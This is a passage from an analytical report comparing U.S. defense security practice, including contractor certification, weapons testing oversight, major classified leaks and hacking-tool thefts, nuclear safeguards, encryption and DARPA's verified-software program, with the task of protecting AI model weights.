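The department had grounds for stopping. SC Media reported an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reports that Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, called the costs "prohibitive." DoD also had too few outside assessors. Experts consulted by Host (2026) in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* said it needed thousands and had about 100.

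Davies also criticized the whole approach, telling a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). An inspection describes a company on one day, and Davies complained that CMMC did nothing to protect production-line machinery. More than half of the 1,100-odd responses to DoD's request for comments favored the pause, though many presumably came from companies that would have had to pay for the inspections. The assessors, who would have earned money from the program, asked how DoD would now prove that suppliers follow the rules. Davies acknowledged that DoD had not yet solved this problem.

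Davies is right about compliance, but a self-assessment is also a compliance check, and a weaker one. DoD asked for ideas on "optimizing self-attestation" in its request for comments, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government.

The main deterrent to a dishonest self-assessment is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that lies to get paid. An employee who reports the fraud can receive a share. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. The company had reported a score of 104 on DoD's scale for SP 800-171, which runs from −203 to 110. Its own consultant later put the true score at −142. According to the department, the company corrected its score almost a year after that, after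 receiving a subpoena.

The case shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. It also shows the limits of the law, which punishes false statements but not poor security, so a contractor that honestly reports a terrible score goes unpunished. The government usually learns of a false score only if someone inside the company reports it, perhaps long after a foreign state has copied the drawings.

### The cuts to DOT&E

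In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. Military Times reported that authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by that September.

Hegseth's memo argued that the office did redundant work that no law required, and estimated that the cut would save $300 million a year. Hegseth also said that troops would get weapons sooner. In a speech that November, he stated the trade-off openly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This reasoning has some merit, since even a thoroughly tested weapon is useless if it arrives after the war. A former senior defense official told Defense One that the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because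 the armed services run the tests themselves and DOT&E provides a second opinion. The official would have worried more about a change in the testing standards.

But an independent assessment matters most when the first assessment comes from the organization that wants the weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list in 2025. The staff who follow individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified programs harder to oversee. The staff warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

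GAO reported no confirmed case of this, and some of the figures look worse than they are. Military Times noted that the oversight list had shrunk from 265 programs to 173 in a year, but some of the programs dropped from it had finished testing, merged or ended. The office also protected its cyber work to some extent by setting up new units for cyber and space and staffing them faster than most of its other units.

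The bigger gap may be in the programs DOT&E does not oversee. DoD increasingly uses a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition for projects it hopes to complete within five years. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list covered 15 of roughly 110 such projects. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests the law otherwise requires, much as managers had avoided cyber assessments before 2014.

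Less oversight does not guarantee faster delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programs had entered the fast route between 2018 and 2025 with immature technology. Immature technology tends to cause delays later, and those delays have little to do with testers.

### How an AI developer's incentives compare

According to the same assessment, major weapon programs take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability. GAO expects that figure to rise because several programs have not yet reported how late they will be. By contrast, leading AI companies release new models months apart.

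AI's shorter development cycle is mostly an advantage for security. A weapon that reaches testers after 12 years may have been designed for the threats of a decade earlier, and the manager who neglected security has probably changed jobs by then. An AI company runs its models on servers it owns or rents, so it can often install a patch within days, without renegotiating a contract or calling a ship back to port. The people who made a mistake are usually still there to correct it.

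AI companies look somewhat better in this comparison because a model release resembles a software upgrade more than a new aircraft, but a patch can't recover weights that a thief has already copied. The data centers that run the models also take years to build, and a company that buys chips or designs a building with a security flaw may be stuck with that flaw for as long as the equipment lasts. Frequent releases leave little time for tests like DOT&E's persistent operations, because an AI company might move on to another model before the red team finishes.

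An AI developer also has more to lose from a theft than a weapons contractor does. The contractor normally keeps its payment even if an enemy hacks the weapon years later, while an AI company owns the model and could lose part of its lead over competitors. But DoD has to fight with the weapons it buys, so the department suffers if they fail, even though the individual manager may not. Much of the harm from a stolen AI model would fall on the public rather than the developer, which was Nevo's argument for government funding. DoD can write its needs into a contract, though it often forgets to, whereas the potential victims of a stolen model have no contract with its developer. Business customers do, but they mostly care about the safety of their own data.

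Defense programs and AI companies also differ in who can delay a release. A weapon needs approval from officials outside its program office, and the law requires a DOT&E report before a major program goes into full production. DOT&E cannot veto the weapon, and the officials who can are often under pressure to field it. Still, the program manager cannot make the decision alone. An AI company's executives can hold back a model the same afternoon, faster than DoD can act. But they are also responsible for the company's revenue, and the cost of each week of delay is visible, while a theft may never be discovered. They face more pressure when a rival releases first.

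AI companies have a weaker testing arrangement than DoD. They can hire excellent attackers at salaries DoD cannot match and give them access to everything, but they can also restrict what the testers attack, keep the results private and replace a firm whose findings they dislike. DoD programs also used to avoid their testers, until department policies began to require cyber tests and an office outside the services' control reported the results to Congress. That independence has proved easier to weaken than to build, since a single memo cut the office roughly in half.

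## How have classified secrets been stolen or leaked?

AI companies would mostly be copying the methods of the agencies that guard classified networks, and those agencies have had some very large losses. Since 2008, a worm has spread through isolated military networks, a few employees and contractors have carried huge numbers of documents out of secure buildings, and the NSA and CIA have lost hacking tools they built to use against other countries. Investigators identified which control failed in several of these cases, and in most of those the thief had permission to be on the network.

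### Malicious code on isolated networks

In 2008, a worm known as agent.btz got into DoD's classified networks, even though DoD keeps them separate from the public internet, which should keep ordinary malware out. According to Threatpost, the infection began at a base in the Middle East when somebody put an infected flash drive into a military laptop. The worm copied itself whenever a user plugged in a storage device, so people who carried drives between networks could spread it. Two years later, William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, publicly blamed a foreign intelligence agency for the breach and said the worm had reached both classified and unclassified networks. Defense One's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) called the worm "relatively unsophisticated."

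The air gap failed, specifically the rules for the drives that people carried across it. DoD took nearly 14 months to clean out the worm, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, and the effort helped lead to the creation of Cyber Command. The military banned removable storage devices outright, then lifted the ban.

Parts of the story remain uncertain. Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, while Threatpost reported that it was. Some insiders doubted that spies were involved, and the worm was reportedly a variant of an older, well-known one. An accidental infection would hardly be more reassuring, because it would mean the air gap failed without anyone attacking it.

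### Insiders and the people who noticed them

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material. Her job gave her access to SIPRNet, DoD's network for information up to the Secret level, and she copied the files onto discs and carried them out. The government had pushed its agencies to share more after the September 11, 2001 attacks, so she could read cables about countries unrelated to her work. Nothing on the network stopped her from downloading them in bulk. Investigators identified Manning because she confided in an online acquaintance, who reported her.

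DoD then blocked most of its classified computers from copying files to removable media. In October 2011, President Obama ordered every agency that handled classified information to set up an insider-threat program.

Nine months later Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the NSA in Hawaii, began downloading documents in bulk. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) put the total at about 1.5 million. He took them from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, the Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. None of his methods required advanced skills. He used download tools that administrators had for legitimate work, searched colleagues' personal drives, and persuaded several co-workers to give him their credentials.

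A fellow administrator noticed how much storage Snowden was using and asked about it, but his answer made it sound like part of the job. The NSA's monitoring didn't flag the copying either, because Snowden's duties included moving large amounts of data between servers. An AI company would face the same problem, since its engineers routinely move enormous files.

The vetting was also poor. A private company reinvestigated Snowden's background for the government in 2011 and found nothing negative. It did not verify his earlier employment at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there, one of whom had recorded six counseling sessions in about six months about his behavior. The only character references the company used were his mother and his girlfriend.

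The committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have stopped the loss or greatly reduced it. It listed automatic detection of misused download tools, a block on removable media for staff who did not need it, and a rule that two people must approve any transfer onto a drive. The committee was judging in hindsight, but two of the three measures concern removable media, which DoD had already tried to control after agent.btz and again after Manning.

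Snowden rejects the committee's conclusions, and other critics have called the review biased, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported. Much of the dispute concerns Snowden's motives and character. An audit that the Department of Defense Inspector General completed in August 2016 separately supports the account of the weak controls.

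After the leak, the NSA drew up 40 security measures, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The inspector general's audit examined seven that seemed most important for controlling people with special access. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two partly. It had failed to carry out the other three, which were to fully monitor privileged users (people with more access than ordinary work requires), reduce their number, and reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media.

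Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people were in either group. Staff manually maintained the list of people who could move data, and the file became corrupted in the months before the leak. Afterward, the agency made them all reapply, counted the applications, and declared a reduction because the count was lower than an old estimate it could not document. It then approved more people month after month. Auditors also found unlocked server racks at at least three of the four sites they visited.

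NSA officials told the auditors that they considered the rapid progress "a good news story" and that no measure could eliminate the risk from insiders. The inspector general agreed about the risk but did not change the findings. The seven measures were the riskiest of the 40, so the NSA may have done better on the rest. But in 2018, ten years after agent.btz, the agency's own inspector general still found unfinished plans for multi-person access to equipment rooms, and removable drives that nobody had scanned for viruses, according to a press article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

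Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, also took secrets from JWICS. The FBI believes he began posting classified information on the chat platform Discord in February 2022, at first as retyped paragraphs and later as photographs of documents. Agents arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

Unlike Snowden, Teixeira aroused suspicion several times. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents:

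- In July or August 2022 a colleague saw Teixeira reading intelligence on Top Secret websites. The supervisor heard about it, and nobody wrote it down.
- In September a colleague saw him copying something from an intelligence product onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had.
- In October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to know classified material that had nothing to do with his job. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives."
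- In January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again. Security officials finally received a report, but a heavily softened one, without the memos that supervisors had written about the earlier incidents.

Three people who understood their duty to report incidents involving Teixeira deliberately did not report them fully. Members of his unit feared that security officials might "overreact." The inspector general estimated that a proper report would have shortened the leak by several months. It could not have prevented the leak, because Teixeira had been posting since February, before the first recorded incident that summer.

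The need-to-know rule failed because many people in the unit believed that anyone with a clearance and a login could read whatever they found on JWICS. Commanders had encouraged the confusion by inviting computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. On night shifts, a crew of three was sometimes alone in the facility, mainly to answer the phones and check the heating and air conditioning. Nobody monitored the printers, so the crew could print as much as they liked. Teixeira's background check had also turned up negative information, but officials granted his clearance anyway, as the rules allowed, and did not tell the unit what they had found.

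The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, according to a CBS News story on the inspector general's findings. MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* says the Air Force also listed steps to tighten access to classified data.

### The agencies' own hacking tools

The loss of hacking tools is the closest parallel to the theft of an AI model's weights, because whoever holds a stolen tool can use it, while a stolen document only gives its reader information.

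In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing software that the NSA had used to break into computers. Investigators were then pursuing a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote machine, where Russian hackers found them (Reuters in Fortune, 2016). More than a year later they still did not know whether the cause was a hack, an insider or both, according to a New York Times report quoted in The Daily Wire's *The NSA Lost Control Of A Cyberweapon*. The FBI had arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who hoarded secret files at home, but *Ghost hackers* (2026) notes that the group stayed active while he was in custody and that prosecutors never charged him over the leaks. The most popular theory is that Russian intelligence ran the group. A decade later, the public does not know which control failed or how long the tools had been missing.

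The leak's effects are much clearer. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that infected computers in at least 150 countries, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The next month Russian hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion in damage. Fortune (2017) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Somebody also adapted another of the published tools to work against newer versions of Cisco's software, according to De Tomas Colatin in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*. A thief with a model's weights could likewise retrain the model for new purposes.

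The parallel with AI model theft is imperfect. Microsoft noted in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that it had released a fix for the Windows flaw on March 14, two months before WannaCry. The fix protected customers against EternalBlue, but many had not installed it. Nobody can send out a fix that disables a stolen model. On the other hand, a thief needs a lot of expensive hardware to make full use of a leading AI model, while an exploit can run on an ordinary computer. A stolen model also loses some of its value when better ones appear.

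Hacking tools were stolen from the CIA in 2016. The agency found out only when WikiLeaks began publishing material about them in March 2017 under the name "Vault 7." The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and blamed an employee. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the theft.

The tools were on a software development network that the agency had certified and accredited as secure, but the task force described its day-to-day security as "woefully lax." Users shared administrator passwords. Most of the cyber weapons were not in compartments, old data stayed available indefinitely, and the network had no effective controls on removable media and no monitoring of user activity. Because of these gaps, the CIA could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and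 34 terabytes.

The network met every CIA requirement that applied to it at the time. The agency protected its main office system fairly well but let the teams running special-purpose systems largely police themselves, because those teams said they needed speed and flexibility. The task force criticized a culture that had too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. AI developers may recognize this arrangement, since their research networks hold the valuable assets and are also where strict controls annoy people most.

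The CIA kept the finished versions of the tools in a separate folder called Gold, and the task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. Gold was better protected, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to steal. Size might slow a thief of model weights too, though it is hard to know how much Gold's size helped and how much the better protection did.

The task force recommended strict need-to-know rules for hacking tools and criticized the agency for never giving any one officer the authority to secure all its systems. In 2020 Senator Ron Wyden, who had obtained the redacted report, warned that the agency was still behind on basic practices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency's Security as "Woefully Lax"*. Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the federal government's minimum cybersecurity rules because it expected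 them to exceed those rules. Wyden called the exemption a mistake in a statement from his office, *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

A more recent theft took place at Trenchant, a part of the US defense contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools exclusively for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an executive there who had once worked for Australia's signals-intelligence agency, stole at least eight components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He made the sales from 2022 to 2025, under contracts worth more than $4 million.

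Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network. Williams had legitimate access to it and copied the code to a portable drive without setting off any alerts, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. In October 2024 the company learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. That month Williams became general manager, and the company had him oversee the employee who carried out the internal investigation. The investigation found no break-in, only that a former employee had connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Williams suspended another employee, who later learned that the company suspected him of stealing exploits, which he denies. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell one more tool, shortly before meeting the FBI agents who were looking for the thief.

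A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost the company $35 million and harmed US and Australian intelligence, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. According to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026), his lawyers said that the tools were not classified, so some government rules on secrets may not have applied. But the company had the air gap that many AI security proposals include, and Williams, who defeated it, was senior enough to supervise the search for the thief.

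It is not public which tools Williams sold. During 2025, Google's researchers found several groups using an iPhone-hacking kit called Coruna. A surveillance company's customer was using it in February, suspected Russian spies had it by July, and by December it was on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency websites, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. L3Harris probably designed the kit, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, but that does not establish that Williams sold it. Coruna still shows how widely such a tool can spread, even though Apple had already fixed most of the flaws it relied on.

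### Contractors and personnel files

Foreign hackers have stolen much military technology without accessing a classified network. In 2009, American newspapers reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter from contractors' computers. Officials said the most sensitive material was on machines with no internet connection. In 2013, DoD began requiring contractors to protect unclassified technical data and report intrusions.

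The suppliers also extend well beyond the United States. In 2016 a hacker took about 30 gigabytes from a small Australian aerospace company, including restricted but unclassified data on the F-35. The Australian Signals Directorate, which investigated, said the company had one person running its computers and still had default passwords on some of its internet-facing services. The intruder had been inside for about four months when another organization tipped off the government.

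In early 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the US Navy's undersea warfare center, the Washington Post reported that June. The stolen data included plans for a new anti-ship missile for submarines. The contractor had kept this material on an unclassified network, although officials said that much of it might count as classified when combined. The classification rules had dealt with each document separately rather than with the whole collection the hackers took. A 2019 Navy review harshly criticized how the service supervised its suppliers, and DoD set up its contractor certification program the same year.

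Hackers whom US officials linked to China stole files on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most background checks for security clearances. This theft was different because it exposed the people who keep the secrets. Many of the files described debts, drug use, mental health treatment and foreign friends, information a foreign intelligence service could use to find people to recruit or blackmail.

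OPM had discovered an intruder in March 2014, watched its activity for two months and then shut the intruder out. By then a second intruder was inside, using a contractor's login. The background files left the network that summer, and OPM's security staff did not notice until April 2015. The agency had not required a second proof of identity at login, and several of its important systems were running without a valid authorization to operate. The government then pushed all agencies to adopt stronger logins and eventually moved background investigations to DoD. An AI company that vetted its staff this thoroughly would build a similar file and would have to guard it as carefully as the model weights.

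### Known failures are not a failure rate

Most of these losses came to light in much the same way.

| Loss | Time from first known theft to discovery | How the owner found out |
|---|---|---|
| Manning | About 4 months | A tip from an online acquaintance |
| Snowden | About 11 months | Newspaper stories |
| NSA tools (Shadow Brokers) | Unknown | The group's own posts |
| OPM background files | About 9 months | OPM's security staff |
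| CIA tools (Vault 7) | About a year | WikiLeaks |
| Teixeira | About 14 months | Documents spreading online |
| Trenchant | About 30 months | Probably a warning from the FBI |

In six of the seven cases in the table, someone outside the organization revealed the loss. We can't infer from this how often defense institutions detect thieves, because the public mostly hears about the thefts that monitoring missed. When monitoring catches someone early, the case usually ends in a quiet dismissal or a classified file.

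The list also overrepresents leakers relative to spies. WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers wanted attention, so the owners eventually learned of their losses, but a foreign service that obtained the same files would keep quiet. The CIA's task force admitted that if a state had taken the agency's tools and published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss." It said the same of the vast majority of data on the agency's special-purpose systems. The public record omits both undetected thefts and secret successes in preventing theft, so nobody outside the agencies can tell whether the true record is better or worse. On systems without monitoring, the agencies may not know either.

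More than four million people held US clearances for most of this period, so Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira represent about one in a million. If there were a hundred equally damaging insiders for each of these four, the rate would be about one in 10,000. For a secret that 1,000 people can reach, the first rate implies a 0.1 percent chance of a serious insider theft over a similar period, and the second implies nearly 10 percent. Both estimates are crude, since most cleared people never see anything as valuable as Snowden did, and foreign services would concentrate on the staff of a leading AI company. But the gap between them suggests that we can learn little about the odds from the famous cases.

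Hindsight also makes it hard to tell whether lax habits led to a leak. Inspectors heard that people in Teixeira's unit followed one another through secure doors, did not enforce badge rules and sometimes left classified terminals unlocked. The published findings do not compare the unit with similar ones that had no leak, which might have the same habits.

Claims about what can happen are better supported than claims about how often it happens. A single case is enough to show that an accredited CIA network can lose at least 180 gigabytes of data without anyone noticing, or that code can leave an air-gapped network on an executive's portable drive.

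The NSA's slow repairs are also good evidence, because auditors measured them directly instead of inferring them from another leak. The agency had money, expert staff, a deadline from its director and the attention of Congress, yet three years later it could not document how many privileged users it had removed. The NSA is only one agency, but the CIA's task force similarly admitted that the CIA had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere in the government.

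System administrators also remain a risk despite these cautions. Snowden and Teixeira both worked in computer support. Two cases could be a coincidence, but there is a clear reason for the risk. People who maintain a system must be able to reach every part of it, though they rarely need to read what it holds. Neither employer had properly separated the ability to maintain the system from the ability to read its contents. AI companies also have people in this role, such as the engineers who keep the computing clusters running.

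These cases are much weaker evidence about the best attackers. Most of the thieves whose methods are public used simple methods, and an operation skilled enough to leave no trace would not be among the known cases. We therefore can't tell from the public record whether Top Secret protection would stop the operations that RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand. JWICS holds the kind of material whose protection RAND used as a benchmark for SL5, but SL5 also requires supervised access, which Teixeira's night shift lacked.

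## Where has defense security worked?

The United States has built about 70,000 nuclear weapons, and as far as the public knows, nobody has stolen one or set one off without authorization. Nobody has published a practical attack on the main cipher that protects US secrets. When a DoD research agency rebuilt the software of a drone and a helicopter, hackers with the complete source code failed to take control of either. These cases are the best evidence for the defense model and give some idea of the conditions it needs.

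### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use and at no other time. The military relies on locks, strict procedures and separate communications to enforce the second requirement.

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, some of which sat on allied aircraft with only a few American guards nearby. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. A thief therefore can't detonate a stolen warhead without the code. Encryption can lock a stored file of model weights in a similar way, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

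Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each member of the pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and normally a crew in a second launch center has to do the same. The rule requires extra staff and slows the work, but it addresses the weakness Snowden exploited, which was that he could copy files onto a drive without anyone else's approval.

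Nuclear launch orders travel over dedicated networks, one of which used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Old equipment with no internet connection is hard for an outsider to reach, but people tend to overestimate how isolated it is. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E examined several decades-old military systems that were widely considered safe from modern attacks. It found newer technology, added outside the original design and security plan, that could give an attacker a way in. DOT&E did not say whether any of these systems were nuclear.

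The safeguards have had embarrassing lapses. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber. Several people skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake. The Air Force did not notice for about 36 hours, during which the bomber sat overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana, and sat there for hours more.

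In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores much of America's weapons-grade uranium. They reached the storage building and painted slogans on it. Alarms went off, but the guards were used to false alarms. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months.

Even the coded locks on nuclear weapons have a disputed history. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros so that it could not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. Britain never put coded locks on its air-dropped nuclear bombs, which it retired in 1998, and crews armed them with a key similar to a bicycle lock key.

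None of these lapses led to a theft or an explosion. At Minot the warheads still had their coded locks, so one layer of protection remained when the procedures failed. But the clean record is weaker evidence of good security than it seems, because the public does not know how many people have seriously tried to steal a warhead. There may have been very few, since a warhead is heavy, its owner will eventually notice it is missing, and a state that wants nuclear weapons would usually rather build its own. Model weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so their owner may not notice the theft.

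The United States also guarded its bombs much better than its knowledge of how to make them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, the equivalent of algorithmic insights in AI. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the American one.

### Government-approved encryption

In the thefts from classified networks where the method is public, the thieves already had access to the readable files, so they didn't have to break the encryption. This suggests that the encryption was among the stronger parts of the system.

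The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the main cipher for both civilian and classified data, gets much of its strength from openness. Designed by two Belgians, it won a public competition that the US standards agency, NIST, ran from 1997 to 2000. The NSA approved it for information up to Top Secret in 2003, and cryptographers around the world have attacked it ever since without finding a practical way to break it. In July 2026 AI improved on one of those attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the new method, which targets a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one and does not affect any system in use.

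Encryption has failed when people mishandled the keys. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985, which let Soviet intelligence read a huge number of naval messages without having to break the encryption itself. Government approval has also misled civilians at least once. The NSA promoted a random-number generator, and in 2007 outside cryptographers showed that it could contain a hidden back door. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after the Snowden leaks strengthened the suspicion. The NSA breaks codes as well as making them, so an AI company can trust its advice more when outsiders have checked it.

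The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 are the most serious recent challenge to this record. They appear to concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line or check a digital signature. The common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that are very hard for ordinary computers but that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST's newer post-quantum standards depend on different problems.

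On December 2, the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards. It said in a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Newsweek that a warning like this is "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

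So far, the weaknesses seem to have done limited damage to the record of government-approved encryption. The NSA's guidance tells operators to find and remove several methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency had not approved any of them for national security systems. The guidance still accepts larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. On this evidence, the weaknesses threaten ordinary websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies more than classified networks.

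That could change once the details are public. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected what well-informed outsiders were saying. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had heard from a source he trusted that an elliptic curve called P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the guidance that somebody might have found an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. Neither claim is confirmed. But the NSA allowed P-256 for Secret information until 2015, when it moved everyone to a larger curve for reasons that puzzled outside cryptographers. If the rumor is right, Secret messages that an enemy recorded before then may become readable.

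The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A cipher can therefore appear secure for decades and still expose the secrets it protected in its first year. Delayed decryption is less of a problem for model weights, which lose value as better models appear, than for a spy's identity.

The NSA deserves credit for starting early. It announced the move to quantum-resistant encryption in 2015, long before these disclosures, and had already decided that new purchases for national security systems must use it from January 1, 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The government is slower to change what it already owns. According to Matishak and Martin, a June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert all their systems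 in the first half of 2027. The companies' job is much easier because they have no satellites or submarines to update.

People have also had less time to build trust in the new standards than in AES. Two of the most important ones use mathematical structures called lattices, and in November Anthropic published results, found by AI, that slightly weaken the mathematics behind them. Otto linked the NSA's warning to those papers, but the companies later said the two were unrelated. According to Soghoian, NIST said it remained confident in the standards. Otto also stresses the practical lesson, which is to build systems whose owners can replace the encryption quickly.

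### DARPA's unhackable helicopter

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for DoD, ran the best experiment on the defense side. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program set out to build vehicles that remote attackers could not take over. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how it worked.

The program used formal verification, in which programmers write an exact mathematical description of what the software must do, then prove that the code matches it for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing can only try some inputs. A computer checks each step of the proof.

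Researchers began with a hobbyist quadcopter, then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. A professional red team attacked the vehicles before the work started and at the end of each of the first two phases.

| Stage | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | Six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle, including a takeover of the quadcopter in flight |
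| Phase 1 | Six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter's code and design documents | No way in |
| Phase 2 | Six weeks with the code of both aircraft, plus full administrator control of one section of the onboard computer | No remote way in, no escape from that section and no disruption of the flight |

The Phase 2 test is more impressive. The researchers divided the aircraft's computer into two sections, separated by a small verified program called seL4. One section ran the critical flight communications, and the other ran ordinary, unverified Linux software for a camera. The researchers then gave the red team access to the camera section. During one test flight, the red team completely wrecked the camera software, and the aircraft kept flying normally.

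According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the original helicopter could not be hacked, but the red team quickly hacked it. DARPA later repeated the attack on the rebuilt version in flight, with two test pilots aboard. The attack failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. Hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference, also failed to break into the drone. In the last phase, the researchers considered a maintenance worker who deliberately loads malicious code and a camera that arrives already infected. Neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

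This is much stronger evidence than a list of installed controls, because the red team attacked the same kind of vehicle before and after the changes, had full documentation, and started one test from inside the system. Many testers in the GAO audit broke into weapon systems with less time and less access.

Still, the rules favored the defenders by excluding physical and hardware attacks, and the proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The test lasted six weeks, which is long for such a test but short for an espionage operation. The red team was also trying to disrupt or take over an aircraft rather than steal a secret from it. seL4's designers proved properties about keeping information separate, but the flight tests did not measure how well a vehicle could keep a file secret. Fisher and colleagues were also not neutral judges, since Fisher had run the program and the other two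 worked at DARPA.

A proof also guarantees only the code it covers, and only if its assumptions hold. Researchers who stress-tested several compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, found bugs even in CompCert, a verified compiler. The bugs were in an unverified part and in the assumptions about hardware. The researchers found no errors in the verified core after six years' worth of computer time.

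The method was labor-intensive. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 480,000 lines and 11 person-years, compared with two person-years to design and write the program. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the labor required has probably fallen a great deal since 2017. But someone still has to decide what to prove, and nobody knows how to write an exact description of correct behavior for a large language model, so the methods suit the software around a model much better than the model itself.

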